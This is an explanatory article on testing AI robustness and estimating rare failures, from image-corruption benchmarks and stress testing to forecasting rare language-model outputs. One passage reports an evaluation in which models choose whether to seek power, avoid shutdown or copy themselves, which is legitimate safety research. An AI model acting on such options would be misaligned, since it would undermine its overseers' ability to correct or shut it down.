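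The article specifies no ε, list of disturbances or maximum error. Paragraph 1 requires "an appropriate level" of robustness, which sounds weaker than paragraph 4. Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 as defining what is appropriate, within the limits of the state of the art and an acceptable remaining risk. They want technical standards to set out how to measure robustness. There is still some time for this, since *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the other.

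Accuracy is the share of right answers on a given set of inputs, and robustness is usually a comparison between two accuracies. Different ways of comparing them can rank models differently. Suppose fog lowers model A's accuracy from 90% to 80% and model B's from 60% to 52%. B loses fewer percentage points (8 against 10), but A keeps a larger share of its accuracy (89% against 87%). Either supplier could claim to have the more robust model, although A is 28 percentage points more accurate in fog.

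*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats robustness as one of four parts of reliability in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a booking database. The other three are consistency over repeated runs, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (limits on the harm from failures). The paper's overall reliability score leaves out safety because an average would hide rare catastrophes.

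Their measure separates consistency from accuracy. Each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at that task. Suppose two agents both succeed in 60% of all runs. The first always completes the same three tasks out of five and always fails the other two, so every task scores 1. The second succeeds in three out of five runs at every task, so every task scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. A company can avoid giving the first agent the two tasks it fails, but the second agent may fail at any of the five.

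### Disturbance benchmarks

The best-known test of the second meaning is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It applies 15 kinds of disturbance at five strengths to the test images, which makes 75 altered versions of the test set. The tester runs a finished classifier on all of them and records the error rate for each. Some disturbances are harder than others, so the tester adds up the classifier's five error rates for each kind and divides the sum by that of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick:

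corruption error for c = Σₛ E(c, s) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(c, s)

The mean of the 15 results is the mean corruption error (mCE). An mCE below 1 means that the classifier makes fewer errors than AlexNet on disturbed images, but this may be because it makes fewer errors on all images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, therefore adds a relative measure that first subtracts each network's error on clean images.

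A network can improve on corruption error without improving on relative error. Suppose AlexNet's error is 40% on clean images and 80% in fog, and a newer network's is 20% and 60%. The newer network's corruption error is 60 / 80 = 0.75, a clear improvement. Its relative error is (60 − 20) / (80 − 40) = 1, because fog raises both networks' error by 40 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in real classifiers. Relative robustness hardly changed between AlexNet and the later ResNet family.

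Under the 2018 version of the benchmark, developers should not train on any of the 75 disturbances, because the aim is to measure performance on new ones. A network trained on artificial fog may do well on that fog but no better than before on dirt. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* notes that research groups have prepared the images in slightly different ways, so published scores may not be comparable.

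The same method now serves for agents, with broken tools in place of foggy pictures. Rabanser and colleagues made a fifth of the agents' tool calls run into a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error. In a separate test they renamed fields and changed date formats in the data that the tools returned. They score robustness as

R = min(accuracy with the change / accuracy without it, 1)

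so an agent that completes 20% of its tasks in both conditions gets a perfect score. Most models scored close to 1 on faults and on changed formats.

The fault test seems to have been mild. In the published outline of the program, each fault triggers up to three automatic retries, which succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so all three fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases. If the experiments followed that outline, only about 2% of calls returned an error to the agent. An agent that makes 20 calls per task would then encounter no errors in about two-thirds of its tasks. Rabanser and colleagues warn that their changes represent only some of those that agents meet in practice and leave out, for example, reorganised databases and new versions of a tool's interface.

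### Tests without a right answer

All of these scores require knowing the right answers, but for many inputs nobody knows them, or finding out would be impractical. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing avoids it by checking a relation between two or more outputs. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that labels the sentiment of a text. Replacing a word with a synonym should not change the label.

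The tester takes a review such as "The film was dull", which does not need a label. A program rewrites it as "The film was boring", and the model classifies both versions. If it labels one "negative" and the other "positive", the relation does not hold and at least one answer must be wrong, but the tester still has to find out which.

Relations can also require the output to change in a particular way. If a program mirrors a road image, the positions of all detected pedestrians should be mirrored too. If it removes a pedestrian, the count should fall by one. The synonym test is close to the first meaning of robustness, except that a judgement about language replaces the distance ε. That judgement can be wrong, because "cheap" and "inexpensive" are synonyms in a dictionary, but a review that calls a hotel cheap may be a complaint. The model may then be right to change its label, but the test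 would still count the change as a failure.

Metamorphic tests can also miss errors, which is harder to notice than a false alarm. A model that labels every review "positive" passes every synonym test, as does one that misreads both versions of a sentence in the same way. Passing is therefore weak evidence of correctness, because these tests only detect inconsistencies. Testing more relations helps. For example, a model that always answers "positive" would fail a test that turns praise into criticism and requires the label to change.

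The main advantage of metamorphic tests is scale. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on three language models using 36 relations. People could hardly have labelled that many answers by hand. The choice of relations is still a limit. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes an open-source tool for such tests that implements only 36 of the 191 relations its developers have collected.

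### Covering combinations of conditions

Another approach is to list the conditions that matter and test them in combination. Ten conditions with two values each, such as day or night and rain or no rain, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Testing them all may be possible in simulation but is expensive on a road. If most failures come from a single condition or from two together, a tester can instead make sure that every pair of values appears in at least one test. There are 45 pairs of conditions, each with four combinations of values, for a total of 180. Each test covers 45 of these, and six well-chosen tests can cover all 180.

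| Condition | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Heavy traffic | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Curve | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hill | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dark clothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parked van | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cyclist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
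| Roadworks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A 1 means the condition is present. Test 1 has no conditions present, so it covers "both absent" for every pair. Each condition is present in exactly three of the other five tests, and no two conditions have the same three. Any two sets of three tests out of five must overlap, so every pair of conditions is present together at least once. Because the sets differ, each condition in a pair is also present at least once without the other.

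These six tests leave 1,018 of the 1,024 combinations untried. Night and rain occur together only in test 2, where the pedestrian wears light clothing. A detector that always fails on dark clothing at night in the rain, and works otherwise, would fail on 128 combinations, an eighth of the total, and still pass all six tests. Covering every group of three conditions would take more tests, and those could still miss a failure that depends on four.

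A pass also applies only to the scene the tester built. In the table, one rainy night with one pedestrian represents every rainy night, but the model may respond differently if the pedestrian stands a metre further left. Like the tables of driving conditions that Bogdoll and colleagues discuss, the method can't cover a condition that nobody listed.

### Counting neurons

Since no list of conditions is complete, some researchers have looked inside the network for a measure of how thorough a set of tests is. Conventional software testers measure how many lines of a program their tests run. This says little about a neural network, because almost any input runs the same few lines of code, and what differs is the numbers. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposes counting neurons, the small units of a network that each compute one number from the outputs of others. A neuron counts as active for an input if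 its number exceeds a threshold t. For a set of test inputs T,

neuron coverage = (neurons active for at least one input in T) / (all neurons)

The 10,000 images in the standard test set activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks that recognise handwritten digits. That seemed to leave room for better tests, and DeepXplore generates inputs that activate more neurons and for which several networks give different outputs.

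*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) disputes the value of neuron coverage. It cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought coverage close to 100%, and reports corner-case behaviour that appeared only after coverage was complete. These results are hard to reconcile with DeepXplore's figures unless coverage depends heavily on the network and the threshold. If it does, an outsider can learn almost nothing from a developer's claim of 95% coverage.

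Tests that activate every neuron at least once can still miss failures, because a failure may depend on which neurons are active together, and a thousand neurons have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on-off patterns. Activating every neuron at least once is like having each of the ten conditions in the table present at least once, which a single test could do.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes several finer measures, including one that divides each neuron's range of values on the training data into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts values outside that range, in the neuron's "corner case regions". An input that produces such a value has had an unusual effect inside the network, but the output may still be good. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding in its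 title, which is another reason not to treat coverage as evidence of robustness. Coverage may still help a program find new test inputs, but a high figure is no reason to stop testing.

### Searching for failures in simulation

A tester who wants failures can also search for them directly. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a method that looks for the most likely way in which a system can fail in a simulator. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

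maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

The s are the successive states of the simulated world, the a are the actions the search program chooses, such as a pedestrian's movements, and E is the set of states that count as failures, such as collisions. The program resets the simulator, then repeatedly chooses an action and lets the simulator compute the next state until a failure occurs or time runs out. It then receives a score that is higher for failures and for more likely events. Over many runs it learns to choose actions that score well, a technique called reinforcement learning. It does not need access to the internals of the system under test.

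Maximising the probability makes the search favour plausible accidents over absurd ones. Suppose a pedestrian can cause a collision by one sudden turn with a probability of 0.001, or by three odd movements with a probability of 0.05 each. The three movements together have a probability of 0.05³ = 0.000125, so the search should rank the sudden turn higher because it is eight times as likely. *Adaptive Stress Testing* applies the method to a prototype system for avoiding collisions between aircraft to find the most likely near misses. An extension searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which helps developers check whether an update has made something worse.

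Adaptive stress testing tends to find failures that teach developers little. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that it tends to find crashes no driver could have avoided and to find the same types of failure repeatedly. When they built knowledge about driving into the search, it found a wider variety of failures.

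Another obstacle is that realistic simulators are slow. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) first searches for failures in a cruder, faster simulator and then adapts them to a realistic one. This took far fewer steps in the realistic simulator than searching there directly. But a failure that depends on fine detail, such as reflections on a wet road, may not occur in the crude simulator, and then the first search cannot find it.

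A search of this kind does not show how many failures remain. If it finds 40 failures in one model and 10 in another, the second model may be safer, or the search may suit the first model better, or the 40 may be one failure in 40 variations. Two different searches that find the same failures may have found nearly all of them, or only those that are easy to find. Correcting the known failures still leaves the number of unknown ones uncertain. If the simulator contains no vehicles towed at an angle, a search cannot find the failure that caused the two collisions in Phoenix. Finding a failure proves that the system can fail in that way, but estimating how often it fails in use requires other methods.

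### Rewording and repeated runs

Robustness is simpler to test in language models, because people constantly ask for the same thing in different words. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to reword about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six well-known benchmarks, five times each. They kept the answer options in their original order and gave the questions to 34 models. Scores fell significantly on the reworded questions, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable.

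The stable ranking offers limited reassurance because the models' scores were so widely spread. Their average scores on the benchmarks ranged from 24% to 87%, and six models scored 24%, which is no better than guessing among four options. Losing a few points would not move a model far in this ranking, but it could easily reverse the order of two good models, which are the ones a buyer would compare.

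*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that the accuracy of two small open models on school science questions fell by 6 to 10 percentage points when the questions were reworded. On 300 of the easier questions, the Qwen model fell from 90% to 84%, a net loss of 18 correct answers. The models did the rewording themselves, so some of the loss may come from rewordings that changed a question's meaning.

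Rabanser and colleagues extended the test to agents. They ran 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. They dropped 24 other airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Each agent attempted each task five times. The agents also received five rewordings of every task, with the typing errors and abbreviations of a hurried customer.

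Even identical requests often led to different results. Where the settings allowed it, the team had switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words, so the variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. Repeated runs matter because a single success can mislead. An agent that succeeds in 80% of independent runs has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five.

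Sensitivity to rewording varied widely between models. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but the accuracy of several fell sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does limited damage in the airline tasks because the agent has only a few valid actions to choose from. In an open web search, a misreading can send the agent in the wrong direction, and each further step adds to the error.

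However, the rewordings were not always equivalent. In one published example, the task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and makes the task to find the population of Paris, which completes part of the original task for the agent. Such rewordings would make an agent look more robust than it is, and others may have made tasks harder.

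### Unusual instructions

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests unusual tasks instead of rewording ordinary ones. Its instructions conflict with what models usually learn in training. The 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, include requests for program code without comments, advice without lists or paragraphs, and a set number of wrong answers. Some questions are flawed. In one, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must choose their total over 20 days from 1516, 1517, 1518 and 1519. The right answer is 1520, so the model should point out that no option is correct.

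OpenAI's o3-high had the best overall score in English, at 75.7%, and the lowest score was 30.4%. Results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models show the effect of "thinking", in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before answering.

| Score in % | All questions, English | All questions, Chinese | Flawed questions, English | Flawed questions, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 54.2 | 70.6 | 5.9 | 17.0 |
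| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 40.3 | 43.3 | 34.8 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 49.2 | 61.6 | 11.1 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, not thinking | 30.4 | 31.4 | 27.0 | 34.1 |

Thinking raised the overall score in every case but lowered the score on flawed questions. Each language has only 45 flawed questions, but the drop appears in both languages and both model sizes. The paper concedes that its instructions may have little practical use and compares them to IQ test puzzles.

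In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) used more realistic instructions. They collected rules from public software projects' instruction files for programmers and coding agents, and added others to fill gaps. A rule requiring short function names tests nothing if the agent always writes short names anyway. The team therefore ran tasks without the rules to see what agents do by default, and labelled the rules that go against these habits. For some rules they had no such evidence and relied on their own judgement.

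Twelve models each worked through 60 programming tasks three times, which gave 37,616 verdicts on whether an agent had followed a rule. Overall compliance ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%. Every model did worse on rules that opposed the default, by 5.8 percentage points on average, and compliance with those rules ranged from 66.1% to 78.6%.

That figure understates the difference, because the overall score includes the awkward rules, which account for about 52% of the verdicts. If that share holds for each model, compliance with the remaining rules is about 12 points higher than with the awkward ones. Another language model contributed to 87% of the verdicts, so some may be wrong. The team also chose the 60 tasks partly because the models performed differently on them in a pilot test, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to everyday programming.

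### Whether more capable models fail less on rare inputs

More capable models mostly fail less in absolute terms. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest compliance in Harness-IF, both overall and on the rules that opposed its habits. The larger Qwen3 models scored higher than the smaller ones on Inverse IFEval. *RoParQ* (2025), another test of reworded questions, finds that robustness typically grows with model size, although gaps remain.

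As models get better, their performance on unusual inputs tends to improve less than their average performance. Claude Opus 4.7 broke 14.1% of all rules and 21.4% of those that went against its habits, a ratio of about 1.5. StepFun-3.5, which had the lowest overall compliance, broke 27.9% and 33.8%, a ratio of only 1.2. Claude's failures were fewer but more concentrated on the unusual rules. Rabanser and colleagues similarly found only small gains in overall reliability over two years in which accuracy rose steadily. Smaller models were often at least as consistent over repeated runs as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

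Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. This is true by definition at 100% accuracy, since a model that never fails is also consistent and robust. They answer that current agents are far from 100% on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder tasks. The objection is stronger for a narrow, unchanging task, where accuracy could approach 100%, though even then the figure would apply only to the inputs that someone tested.

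None of these studies measures how often its inputs occur in actual use, so none settles how robust models are to inputs that are rare there. Rewording is common, and many of the rules in Harness-IF come from real projects, so a rule that opposes a model's habits can still be an everyday request. The televisions question is probably rare in that exact form, but people often ask questions with a mistaken premise. The thinking versions of Qwen3 handled such questions worse than the versions without thinking, so a buyer cannot assume that a model with a better overall score handles every kind of unusual input better.

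## How often rare failures occur, and how that is estimated

Suppose a developer runs a system 10,000 times on inputs from actual use and sees no failure. The failure rate, which is the probability that such an input leads to a failure, could be zero. It could also be high enough to cause failures every day once millions of people use the system. If the rate is p, a single trial is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the luckier the developer must have been. Statisticians usually draw the line where such luck has a probability of 5%:

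(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if a system completes 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If people use the system 100 million times a day, that result is compatible with 30,000 failures a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure rate of one in a million means 2,500 failures a day.

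The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound, so tests with no failures are poor at comparing systems. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, and a version of it with further training on secure code. Each had to write a line of code that compares two secret tokens safely. In 2,000 runs each, both typically had no failures, so both got an upper bound of 0.15%. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show by counting failures that the further training had helped.

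Estimating a rare failure rate by counting takes many trials because the precision depends on the number of failures observed. A count of k failures has a typical error of about √k, so a developer needs about 100 failures for a relative error of 10%. If one trial in a million fails, observing 100 failures takes about 100 million trials.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that an automated fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than the human rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper bound on the rate at 3/n after n miles without a death. Ten million miles without a death would only show that the rate was below 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. A single death would raise the upper bound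 to about 4.7/n, so the fleet would then need about 435 million miles. A fleet could estimate the rates of more common events, such as minor collisions, much sooner.

### When the rule of three misleads

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If a tester runs 100 prompts 100 times each, there are 10,000 trials but only 100 different inputs. A model that always fails on 1% of possible prompts and never on the others has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 trials. Here n should be closer to 100, which gives a bound of 3%.

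It also assumes that the trials come from actual use. A million clean miles in dry weather say very little about snow. Software updates cause a related difficulty, because miles driven with the old version are direct evidence only about the old version. (The same rule shows how many clean trials a developer needs after correcting a fault.)

Finally, someone has to recognise a failure when it happens. If the tester or an automatic checker notices half of all failures, the rule limits the rate of noticed failures to 3/n, so the limit on the actual rate is 6/n. If nobody can recognise the failure, as with a plausible but false answer on an obscure subject, no number of trials without a noticed failure gives a limit on its rate.

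### Needing fewer trials

A tester who knows where failures are likely can use importance sampling, which draws the dangerous cases more often and then corrects for having done so. Let u(x) be the probability of input x in actual use and t(x) its probability in the test. Let F(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

failure rate = average of F(x) · u(x)/t(x) over inputs drawn from the test distribution

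Suppose again that 0.2% of road images show a pedestrian at night, and that a detector misses 5% of these pedestrians and makes no other errors. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 images contains about two pedestrians at night and will probably show no failures. If the tester instead draws half of the sample from images of pedestrians at night, it contains about 500 of them and 25 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.002/0.5 = 0.004, so the estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.004/1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate.

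The method depends on the tester's idea of where failures are likely. In this example, an unexpected failure on one of the other images would have a weight of 0.998/0.5, or about 2. It would count as much as 499 failures at night and raise the estimate twentyfold. If the test distribution never produces some type of failure that occurs in use, the estimate leaves it out.

In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling to driving tests. They trained the vehicles around the test car to make dangerous moves more often than real drivers do, then reweighted the results to estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic. This speeds up testing because the car no longer spends most of its time in uneventful traffic. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how accurately ordinary traffic is modeled, because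 that model is used to compute the weights.

Splitting does not require the tester to choose a new distribution. It breaks a rare event into a series of likelier steps:

P(crash) = P(step 1) · P(step 2 | step 1) · P(crash | step 2)

For example, step 1 could be that a pedestrian comes within ten metres of the car, and step 2 that the distance falls below two metres. If the chances of reaching step 1, of going from step 1 to step 2, and of going from step 2 to a crash are each 1 in 100, the crash has a probability of 1 in a million. The tester runs 1,000 simulations, keeps the ten or so that reach step 1, and copies them until there are 1,000 again. Each copy starts from the situation its original had reached but continues differently, and about ten copies reach step 2. The tester copies those in the same way, counts how many end in a crash, and multiplies the three observed shares to estimate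 the crash probability. This takes 3,000 runs. With the same number of runs, direct sampling would have a 0.3% chance of seeing even one crash.

With about ten successes at each stage, the estimate may easily be off by half, but it will usually have the right order of magnitude. Each probability in the product must be conditional on the earlier stages. Suppose a car has three safeguards and each fails in 1% of cases. All three fail together once in a million cases if the failures are independent, but once in a hundred if fog causes all three.

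### Small language models with known answers

To check any of these methods, researchers need a case where they know the true probability. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) created such cases with very small models. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and these models always output the token with the highest logit. Wu and Hilton wanted to know how often a random input would lead to a particular target token.

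The researchers tested the estimation methods on three models, with one, two and four layers, and eight types of random input, such as English words, Spanish tokens and strings of hexadecimal characters. They drew each token of an input independently. To find the true probabilities, they ran every model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type. They then selected target outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, usually 256 for each pairing of model and input type. They allowed each method about 65,000 model calls, so few that direct sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

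Two of the methods use importance sampling. The first calculates how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit, then makes the helpful tokens more common, repeating this in batches. It treats the positions separately, so it can miss tokens that matter only in combination. The second method changes one token at a time in a random walk that spends more time on inputs with a high logit for the target. Because it scores the whole input, it can find such combinations.

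The other two methods extrapolate without finding an input that produces the target. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The other, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the model's internal numbers, or activations, just before the output. It splits each record into a part along a direction important for the target and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. This turns 65,000 real records into over four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of artificial records that would output the target, and it is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

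Wu and Hilton scored an estimate e of a true rate r with a loss that depends only on their ratio:

loss = r/e − ln(r/e) − 1

A correct estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The table gives the averages over all eight kinds of input.

| Average loss | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
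| Best single estimate for all targets | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and the random walk had the advantage in the largest model, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. The estimates were still rough. A method would get an average loss of 1.48 if all its estimates were 3.8 times too low, or if all were 11 times too high.

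Even so, Wu and Hilton are more interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling needs to find inputs that cause the failure. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code) of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. The argument is sound, but QLD isn't yet a good example of it. Its accuracy stopped improving with more samples and remained worse than importance sampling's, which suggests that the independence assumption is the problem.

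### What counts as a good estimate

Many of the estimates in this experiment were exactly zero, for which the loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other targets. A developer who needs an estimate in practice doesn't have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace the loss with one that remains finite at zero:

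loss = ∫ (t − r)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = r to t = e

The small constant ε keeps the result finite, and α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5 the two penalties are about equal. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives Wu and Hilton's loss. That loss is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster minimizes expected loss by reporting an honest estimate.

Parulekar and Liu also applied splitting to activations. Their method fits a distribution to the model's activations, draws artificial activations from it and scores each by the target's logit minus the highest competing logit. It discards the lowest-scoring activations, copies the rest and changes the copies at random while keeping their scores from falling below the current threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats the process until the target has the highest logit. Finally, it multiplies together the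 fractions that survived each round.

When under- and overestimates counted equally, this method beat all the others on Wu and Hilton's test cases in the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted more (α = 2), QLD did better because its estimates tend to be too high. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest targets.

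Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on how much harm overestimates and underestimates would each do. That is reasonable when choosing between existing methods, but a tendency to overestimate is an unreliable safety margin because nobody chose its size and it may vary between inputs. A developer who fears underestimates could instead use the less biased method and multiply its result by a stated factor. However, the splitting method produced some severe underestimates, mostly on hexadecimal text, because the fitted distribution did not match the extremes of the real one.

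### Forecasts for millions of queries

Real failures usually involve more than one token, and the inputs are not random strings. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues studied commercial models from Anthropic, where most of the team worked. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same query can produce a refusal nine hundred times and a harmful answer once. They call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. It gives testers information even about queries that have not yet produced a failure.

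The method measures this probability for a sample of queries and tracks how the highest values grow with sample size. Suppose the top 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect the same factor for each further tenfold increase in sample size. The exponent for the worst query in 10,000 would then be about 2.7, and for the worst in 100,000 about 1.8, a probability of 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues transform the probabilities so that this relationship becomes a straight line, fit the line to the ten highest values and extend it.

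They forecast three quantities. One is the elicitation probability of the worst query. Another is the share of queries above a chosen threshold. The last is the probability of at least one failure if the model answers each query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The probability of at least one failure can be high even when each query is very unlikely to cause one. For 100,000 independent queries, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, it is about 63%.

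For the misuse tests, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained without refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a key word in it, because a model can calculate this without generating thousands of answers. For the worst-query forecasts, they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the transformed values. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so 1 means a factor of ten.

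| Forecast | Ten highest values | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, misuse | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, misuse | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, misuse, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The last row comes from a different test, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for assistants in areas such as sales and medicine. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

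An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, although 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the others were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so they erred on the safe side more often. In a smaller test, the team generated actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key words, and the average error for the worst query was only 0.17 powers of ten.

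Based on these results, the method is useful for warning that a failure is likely at a larger scale, but not for estimating an exact rate. The results also cover only increases of up to a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, which Jones and colleagues could not check because generating the queries would have cost too much.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

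Very small elicitation probabilities are hard to measure. Three papers from 2026 address this by estimating how often a model gives a rare kind of answer to one fixed prompt.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from statistical physics to estimate how often TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on simple children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read. Difficulty is measured by the automated readability index, which rises with the length of words and sentences. The method cuts a finished story at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version according to a rule that favours less readable text. It strengthens this preference in ten steps to collect stories from the whole range of readability, then reweights them to recover the model's ordinary probabilities.

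Dorman and colleagues ran this method and direct sampling for about 400 million tokens each. Direct sampling produced few or no stories at the extremes, while the biased method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower. Its estimates had not fully converged, however. Some of the lowest probabilities changed by nearly their own size between the halfway point and the end of the run, so the researchers trust only the order of magnitude. Many of the least readable stories repeated a syllable dozens of times, and the model assigned this text a fairly high probability. A developer could stop some of these stories early by counting repeated tokens.

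Liu and colleagues use a method closely related to splitting, called weighted ensemble sampling. The model begins many answers at once, and at regular intervals the method sorts the unfinished answers into groups. Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look likely to become toxic. The method may continue 50 copies from this pair and 50 from the other 98. Each copy from the pair then has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004, and each of the others has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196. If five copies from the pair and none of the others end up toxic, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%. Poor grouping makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, because the weights always add up to the original total.

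Liu and colleagues first group answers by the model's activations, when the text contains few signs of toxicity, and later by a toxicity score. With 14,336 samples from TinyStories-33M, their best version gave an average estimate of 1.25 in 100,000 for one prompt, close to the reference value of 1.24 in 100,000. The reference comes from about 13 toxic stories among a million and is itself uncertain by over a quarter, so the agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. The estimates also varied between repetitions by more than their average, so a single run could be far off. By the paper's own measure, the best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, while grouping by the toxicity score alone was less efficient.

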